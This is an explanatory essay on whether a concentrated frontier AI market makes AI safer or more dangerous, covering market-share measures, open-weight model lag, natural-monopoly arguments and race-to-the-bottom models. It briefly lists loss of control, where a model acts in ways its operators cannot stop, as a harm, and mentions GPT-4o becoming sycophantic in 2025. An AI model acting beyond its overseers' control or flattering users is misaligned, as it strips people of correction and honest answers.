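# Whether a concentrated frontier AI market helps or hurts safety

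## How many companies build frontier AI, and how is concentration measured?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models available, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few organisations build them. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the highest-scoring models, and a second group in the United States and China is some months behind. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether having so few developers makes the technology safer or more dangerous.

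Those who think concentration makes AI safer argue that developers have less reason to rush out an untested model when there are few of them. A few developers can also agree on precautions more easily, and a government has fewer companies to inspect and fewer sites to protect from theft. Some would go further and merge a country's frontier development into a single project. Opponents answer that a small field weakens the competition that pushes companies to fix their products, puts great power in few hands and leaves many users dependent on the same systems. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023) that if an industry relies on the models of two or three companies, one malfunction can do damage across the whole industry, and market pressure will do little to speed up the repair.

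Both sides of the debate use the word "concentration" loosely. It means the degree to which a few organisations account for a market or an activity, so the level of concentration depends on which activity one counts. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best capability reached so far, but this definition doesn't set a threshold for "near".

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

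Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly has an index of 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms has an index of 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In the four-firm example, the largest firm sells four times as much as the smallest but adds sixteen times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, which is about 3.3 in this example.

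The US agencies that review mergers, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, treat any market that scores above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates this threshold with markets of five equal firms, which score 2,000, and six equal firms, which score 1,667. The four-firm example is far above the threshold. If a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies must rebut that presumption. The increase is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

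The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and returned to it in the 2023 guidelines. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was using those guidelines for AI mergers in January 2026. The threshold is a warning sign about competition and was not derived from the risk of accidents or attacks. The 2023 guidelines also let the agencies count significant competitors instead of computing the index when shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates the main competitors from smaller rivals. Both conditions hold in frontier AI.

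The HHI usually measures sales. Arguments about AI safety also depend on the number of frontier developers, the leader's margin over the next developer, and how far behind open-weight models are. (Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.) The HHI can be a poor guide to these. If two developers have equally good models but one makes 90 percent of the sales, the HHI is 8,200 even though neither has a technical lead. Ten developers with equal sales give an HHI of only 1,000, but if one is a year ahead of the others, it alone has the most dangerous capabilities. Releasing last spring's best model as a free download might hardly change a sales-based HHI, even though anyone could then run the model.

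### Developers at the frontier

No official list of frontier AI developers exists. Epoch AI, a research group that collects much of the public data on the industry, keeps a database of companies near the frontier but has no formal criteria for including them. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one scale, so models can be compared even after individual tests become too easy.

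In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on that index at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps a separate index, which the same three companies lead. In mid-November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

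Counting by resources gives a larger number. Epoch AI names five best-resourced frontier developers, adding Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, to the three leaders. At the end of 2025, these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI alone probably used 10 to 15 percent, so computing power was spread across more companies than top scores are.

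Chinese developers are slightly behind the American leaders. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and the best models from Alibaba and Z.ai about 150, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so those counts probably overstate how well the model compares. A strict cut-off therefore gives three frontier developers, all American, while a looser one that also includes Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek gives nine.

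The leader's margin is very small. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied, three points ahead of Google. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points equals roughly two and a half months of progress. The margin also changes fast. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September, had scored 157. By late November the two leaders had released new models, which Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed at the top of Epoch AI's index. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave each company a model score of 174 and called the frontier a two-horse race.

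Which company leads depends on the skill tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that OpenAI's model had set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Such scores mostly cover models that outsiders can use. If a company keeps a much stronger model to itself, its lead is larger than any public index shows.

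### Shares of sales and use

Revenue is far more concentrated than capability. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Almost every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion. The Decoder, citing an analysis by the news site The Information, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups.

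The HHI depends on how the market is defined. Among the 34 start-ups, it is at least 3,960, the score if Anthropic and OpenAI split their 89 percent equally, and any unequal split raises it. For generative AI as a whole, You and Bye cite estimates of $175 billion a year in June and nearly $200 billion by late August. With the larger total, Anthropic has about 33 percent of the market and OpenAI 20 percent, and together they contribute about 1,460 points to the index. With the smaller total, they contribute about 1,900. The other firms would add to these figures, but nobody has published the shares needed to calculate how much. The HHI is therefore more than twice the American threshold under one plausible market definition, while under the other these two companies alone bring it close to the threshold.

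The revenue figures are uncertain. You and Bye point out that when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the cut it receives, which inflates Anthropic's share. Parekh's late-November figures were $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. But Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, had already put OpenAI at $50 billion in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gave the same figure for the end of November. Anthropic has 54 or 62 percent of the two companies' combined revenue, depending on which OpenAI figure is right. A larger problem is that much of the evidence on shares omits Google, one of the three frontier developers. Google's AI income is included in the accounts of a much bigger business,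 Epoch AI has concentrated on the revenue of specialist AI companies, and a list of start-ups leaves Google out.

Usage is another measure of concentration, and it can differ from revenue because cheap or free models can be heavily used but earn little. Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. The asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent by the end of June 2026. The revenues of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were meanwhile only in the order of a billion dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a wider group of six leading Chinese firms earns about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and some of the group's AI income comes indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

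OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Wing VC concedes in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that people using ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao directly generate far more traffic than the service does. OpenRouter's figures are better evidence of what price-conscious programmers choose than of what people use worldwide.

### The lag of open-weight models

Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model, one that users can reach only through its developer, first matched the best open-weight model's current score. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, except the August figure, which comes from a UK government institute that tests AI models and was reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

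| Published | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The later rows cover narrower skills, so their longer lags do not show that open-weight models are falling further behind. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and the usual estimate of a few months may be too low.

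A lag in months can also hide a wide gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Frontier ability rises in jumps, so an open-weight model can match a recent closed model and still be far below the newest one. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model at 160 in cybersecurity and the best closed models at 171.

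### The harms that "safety" covers

"Safety" is as broad a word as "concentration". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider risks to society, among them market concentration itself. For the dispute over concentration, five kinds of harm matter most:

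- Accidents and loss of control, in which a model does damage that nobody intended or acts in ways that its operators cannot stop.
- Misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or to make a biological weapon.
- Theft of weights, after which a criminal group or a foreign state can run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards.
- Seizure of power, in which company leaders or officials use advanced AI to escape the checks that normally bind them.
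- Simultaneous failure, in which many users of one model, or of several models with the same weakness, suffer the same fault at the same time.

Concentration may reduce some of these harms and increase others. If two frontier developers merged and kept only one line of models, thieves would have one fewer target and the merged company would have one fewer rival to race. But a single fault would reach the customers of both, and one board would hold the power that two held before. Misuse might hardly change, because anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. The danger from misuse therefore depends heavily on how good those models are, and the ones Moonshot and Z.ai have already released would remain available even if Anthropic and OpenAI merged.

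## Is the market likely to stay concentrated?

Any safety benefit of having few developers lasts only while others cannot catch up. Suppose the three leading companies all kept a model with dangerous hacking skills away from the public. If a fourth company could match that model six months later and publish the weights, their caution would only delay public access to those skills by six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, though months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, could develop working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

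Economists and lawyers have argued since 2023 over whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Their positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards monopoly but saw intense competition behind them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also describe a handful of companies at the frontier, trailed by "fast followers" that match the leaders' earlier capability some months later at much lower cost. The two sides disagree about whether the leaders can widen their lead over these followers.

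### Training costs

Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide the output,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for all its customers. One company would spend $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $3.5 billion apiece, or $7 billion in total. The total is $1 billion higher because the second company has to train its own model.

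Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that AI has this cost structure and that the fixed part is growing quickly. Spending on computing for frontier training runs had roughly tripled every year. As competitive models become more expensive to develop, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many entrants lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. They also think rising costs help explain why larger companies absorbed the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai in 2024.

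Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expect only one or a few foundation models (large models that other companies adapt) to survive in many fields. They add that a few large companies own most of the cloud computing capacity a new developer would need, and that open-weight models need the same capacity to reach many users.

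Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs matter only in relation to demand. The example above uses their figures of about $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to run OpenAI's models, and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. The inequality still holds with those figures, but a second developer raises the industry's total cost by only 17 percent. Customers who prefer the second product could easily cover that, and many people pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each is better at some things. If training cost $20 billion and running costs stayed the same, a second developer would raise the total by 80 percent.

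The dispute depends on whether training costs or revenue grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra left open. They also note that published estimates usually omit trial runs, so the true fixed cost is higher than the $1 billion estimate. But revenue has grown a lot too, and by August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning over $100 billion a year, enough to pay for several very expensive training programmes.

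Past forecasts have a mixed record. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, they reported that 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4 and that xAI had built one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. Entry at the top has since slowed. The five companies in their September 2024 ranking (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) are the same five that Epoch AI now lists as the best-resourced frontier developers.

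### User data

Narechania and Sitaraman's second argument is that user data could give the company with the first popular product an "insurmountable lead". The company collects recent, relevant data from its users and trains on it. The improved product then attracts more users, who provide more data.

Korinek and Vipra think that learning from users does help leading AI companies stay ahead, but much less than network effects do in social media, where each user benefits directly when others join. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from users can even favour the company that is behind, if extra data quickly loses its value. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, adds that developers can get training data free or buy it on a thriving market.

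Goldstein and Salib argue that a change in training methods has made user data nearly irrelevant. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress then depends on how many good problems and simulated workplaces engineers can build. Training on users' preferences can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

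This reply is convincing for mathematics and programming but weaker for work that nobody can easily simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an electrician's job, which a model might have to learn by directing a person on site, and they concede that user data could matter again there. Building simulated workplaces also costs money, so the new methods may have replaced an advantage in users with an advantage in funds and engineers.

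### How fast followers catch up

Two trends make it cheaper for other developers to catch up with the leaders. The first is that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. They compare this to a railway that would soon lose its monopoly because the cost for rivals to lay the same track halved every eight months.

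The second trend is that a model's ability rises slowly with computing. Researchers describe this with a power law, in which the model's error is proportional to computing raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent were −0.1, a developer would need about 1,000 times as much computing to halve the error. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would have an error only 26 percent higher. But a small difference in error can decide whether a model finishes a long task, so the rival's model may be worth much less than the formula implies.

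Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4. V3 cost just over $5 million to train in late 2024, while GPT-4 had cost over $100 million. Critics have pointed out that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model, though the GPT-4 figure also excludes research. V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4, so the comparison shows that a follower can catch up to an earlier model for much less money, but not that it can do so quickly.

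Epoch AI's data offer a better test, and the result is very close to what Goldstein and Salib describe. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI did for GPT-5, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

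### Is the lag still six months?

Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight developers consistently offer what would have been the best model six months earlier. Measurements from 2026 range from about three months to eight:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that a model can complete.
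- The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and most likely six.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Six months is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the lag in 2026, perhaps slightly too long for general ability and about right for cybersecurity. The lag depends on the model as well as the test. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at developing attacks.

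It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But on Epoch AI's broader index, the average gap grew slightly, from 7 points in October 2025 to 8 points in May 2026. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that followers will soon catch up completely, or that they are dropping out.

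Even a constant lag in time means a growing gap in ability if frontier models improve faster than before. Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that "the months are denser now".

Some followers may also depend on the leaders through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Mowshowitz judged that Moonshot had used distillation to some extent for Kimi K3. The Decoder suggested that this may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. A leader could slow these followers by restricting access to its best model.

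### Profits and the incentive to stay ahead

If followers catch up within months, the leaders have little time to recover their costs. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to ideal. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they cannot profit from an improvement. A frontier developer earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, and then it has to build something better.

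So far, being months ahead has been valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of the revenue among specialist AI companies even though free alternatives exist, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman's view that open models won't undo concentration by themselves. They compare open models to Linux and Firefox, which never displaced the dominant operating systems and browsers. But open models are improving. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. They report a growing fear that models will become a commodity, with disastrous results for the leaders' profit margins.

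The frontier could stay concentrated even if profit margins were thin. Goldstein and Salib imagine four leading AI companies that each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 percent as profit. None of them charges monopoly prices, but the most capable systems still come from just four companies. Low margins might even drive some of the leaders out, leaving fewer frontier developers.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

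Korinek and Vipra describe another source of lasting advantage, which they call the intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and run experiments, so it builds the next model faster, and that model speeds up its research further. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its models speed up its research by 50 percent while the follower's models provide a 25 percent speedup. Over the next year the leader makes 18 months' worth of ordinary progress and the follower makes 15, so the lead grows from six months' worth to nine.

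Korinek and Vipra note that the loop works only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. A leader that sells its best model also lets rivals use it, so the leader's advantage is largest when it keeps that model to itself. That would also prevent distillation.

Goldstein and Salib's points about cost and user data do not rebut this argument. Falling training costs help a follower reproduce last year's model, but they do not stop the leader from accelerating. The lag data show no runaway lead among released models up to December 2026, but they do not cover what companies use internally. This argument is the strongest reason to think that concentration could become much greater than it is now, and the hardest to check from outside.

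### What would support each forecast

The most informative sign of lasting concentration would be a widening gap between the leaders' best internal models and the best open-weight ones. Outsiders could see this gap only if developers disclosed when they began using a model internally and how well it performed. If the gap grew from six months to a year, on private tests and across several skills, that would suggest the feedback loop was improving the leaders' models faster than others could imitate them. It would also count against Goldstein and Salib's forecast if a follower needed nearly as much computing as the leader to match an older model, because following would no longer be cheap.

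The forecast that the market will become less concentrated would gain support if open-weight models stayed within about six months of the leaders on private tests while the leaders restricted access to their best systems. That would show that followers can keep up without distilling the leaders' models. A new company reaching the top group would be even stronger evidence, since none has displaced the five American developers that made up that group in 2024.

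Exits and mergers among the leaders are harder to interpret. If one of the three stopped training frontier models because it could no longer afford to, and the other two then raised their prices, the natural monopoly account would look right. If prices kept falling, competition from followers would be the more likely cause of the exit. Either way, there would be one fewer frontier developer, but other companies would soon be able to match what the remaining two had built only in the second case.

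## Do more competitors make each developer less careful?

When followers are only months behind, a frontier developer that holds back a model for extra tests may lose its place, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it can lose market share to less cautious rivals. Many of the possible harms also fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. This externality leaves companies with too little reason to prevent the harm. Together these pressures could cause a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut precautions to keep up until all are less careful than they would jointly prefer.

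Having five competitors instead of two does not necessarily make each developer less careful. Most of the evidence on this point comes from mathematical models, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with a different number of companies. Their results differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and what developers know about each other.

### A race with one winner

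In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

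Since safety can change a team's score by at most 1, μ measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. A careless team will rarely beat a much more able one if μ is 10, but carelessness can easily decide the race if μ is 0.5.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

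Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The chance that it was going to win is 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

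In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety level, so the gain equals the loss. This gives se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en) when μ < en.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can skimp on safety to win a race to build AI. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk of disaster depends on the number of teams (n), how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race (μ), and how bad each team considers a rival's win (e). If μ is at least e times n, the teams choose total safety and the risk is zero. If μ is 1 and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

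Cutting a corner improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with a one-in-five chance of winning is less likely to build the AI that its carelessness would make dangerous, so it has less reason to be careful. The risk also depends heavily on enmity between teams. Halving enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five.

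### When extra teams make the race safer

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they have little other hope of winning, while strong teams can afford to be safe.

When e = 0.5 and μ = 5, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5 in a two-team race or below 3 in a five-team race. A team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 67 percent against one rival and 33 percent against four. Each weak team is less careful in the larger race, but the total risk of disaster falls from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent.

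The total risk falls because the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is weak. With two teams, the chance that both have a capability below 1.5 is (1.5/5)², or 9 percent, and the winner's average risk in those cases is one in three, which gives a total of 3 percent. With five teams, the chance that all are below 3 is (3/5)⁵, or about 8 percent, and the winner's average risk is only one in six, since the best of five weak teams is usually not far below the cut-off. This gives a total of about 1.3 percent.

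This exception is narrow. With the same values of e and μ, the formula gives the lowest risk for four teams, and the risk with eight teams is 4.8 percent, higher than with two. If μ is 1 instead of 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. The exception also requires teams to know little about their rivals. Frontier developers can run the same public tests on each other's released models, so they know a lot about their rivals' abilities, though less about unreleased models.

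### Who can cause the disaster

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

In Polborn's model, each of N developers decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Polborn compares this to the fear during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill people on both sides, whoever built it.

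If there is no catastrophe, a developer with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all developers. The exponent α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. Winning has a value of π and a catastrophe has a value of −1.

In equilibrium, all developers are equally loose, because being stricter than the loosest developer lowers a developer's chance of winning without making anyone safer. Loosening slightly from there raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to α(N − 1)/N². The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to beat a larger field. The harm a developer can expect from loosening hardly falls as competitors are added, since a catastrophe kills it no matter how many others die.

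If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk is 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five. A single developer would take no risk, since it has no competitor to beat.

Polborn's model reverses the usual result because it assumes that any developer can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so the expected harm from being careless shrinks as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, a developer faces nearly all of that expected harm, and the benefit of being careless shrinks instead. If Polborn's example is changed so that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number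 of developers, from 58 percent for two to 69 percent for five.

Polborn's result is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, with any number of developers, there is also an equilibrium in which all of them are completely reckless, because none can reduce the danger by being careful alone. Second, the safest equilibrium depends only on the developer that most wants to win, and Polborn keeps that developer's motivation fixed while adding others. If a third developer joined the two in the example and valued the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 42 to 56 percent.

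Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) raise a similar worry in *To regulate or not*, which simulates developers that copy whichever strategy has done best. When the prize is near and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers would collectively do better by being safe if unsafe work had more than a 33 percent chance of a ruinous setback. But with two developers, imitation leads to safety only if that chance is above 78 percent. Between those figures, they end up unsafe even though they would all prefer that everyone be safe. Adding developers widens this range, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe developer, which then wins.

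The safety of the industry depends on how many developers there are as well as how careful each one is. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent. With two less careful developers, each with an independent 3 percent chance, it is 5.9 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses one model to compare two assumptions about the danger from AI. Developers choose how much of their computing to use for capability research, which brings both the prize and the danger sooner. One version of the model divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so each counts a smaller part of it as their number grows. In this version, two developers use 11 percent of their computing for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four use 95 percent, the most the model allows.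 The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

In the other version, each developer adds the same amount of danger however many developers there are. Each may then become more cautious as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Gan set the model to give a risk of 75 percent for three developers, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the levels of risk are not themselves forecasts.

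Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, which is a poor fit for a market where several companies release comparable models within months of each other. Polborn's assumption of a shared threshold is more realistic if all these models become dangerous at the same level of freedom or ability. If the models have different faults, each new developer adds another source of accidents, and Gan's second version fits better.

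### Dividing an industry's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the more familiar view. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Being careful had no direct cost in Polborn's earlier model, but here each firm has limited resources, and whatever it spends on speed it can't spend on safety.

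If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms makes each firm devote a larger share to speed, because it has more rivals to outpace. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also has a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, AGI has negative expected value even for the firms building it, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

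A firm can be better off joining a race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the firm and winning is worth 40. If the firm stays out, its rivals create a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins, that chance rises to 35 percent, but the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning if the race ends safely. It then expects to lose 35 and gain 0.65 × 0.25 × 40 = 6.5, for a net loss of 28.5. This is better than losing 30 by staying out, but worse than the zero it would lose if nobody raced.

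Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a catastrophe more likely if the field is above the critical size, but less likely if the field is below it, since firms with something to gain from a safe outcome use some of the extra resources to protect that outcome. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That support would be dangerous if the field were still above the critical size, and it is hard to tell whether today's frontier developers are above or below it.

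The assumption that the industry's total resources are fixed suits mergers and break-ups better than new entry. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, they would pool the staff and computers they already have, but a new company usually adds to the total by bringing new investors' money. The newcomer's aims also matter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor.

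### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release a product now or test it and decide later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The company that releases first gains a larger share of the market.

Suppose two companies have similar products, with an 80 percent chance that both are safe, and testing will show by next year whether they are. If they are, the companies will share a market worth $100 million that year. If both wait for the results, they split the market evenly and each expects $40 million. A company that releases alone loses $5 million this year but takes 70 percent of next year's market, so it expects $51 million and its rival expects $24 million. Each company does better by releasing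 early, whether or not the other does. Both therefore release early, and each expects only $35 million.

A race like this is more likely when the first mover's advantage is large and the two technologies are similar. Similarity matters because a company gains most from releasing first when its rival's product would also have been safe enough to sell. In some cases, both companies would be content to wait, but each releases because it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out.

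Similarity between products can also lead companies to wait rather than race. If two products share the same faults and testing is unreliable, each company can learn whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release. Each would rather let the other take the risk, so both may wait even when releasing would raise their combined earnings. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the companies can go from racing, to waiting for each other, to a point where neither would release even if they coordinated.

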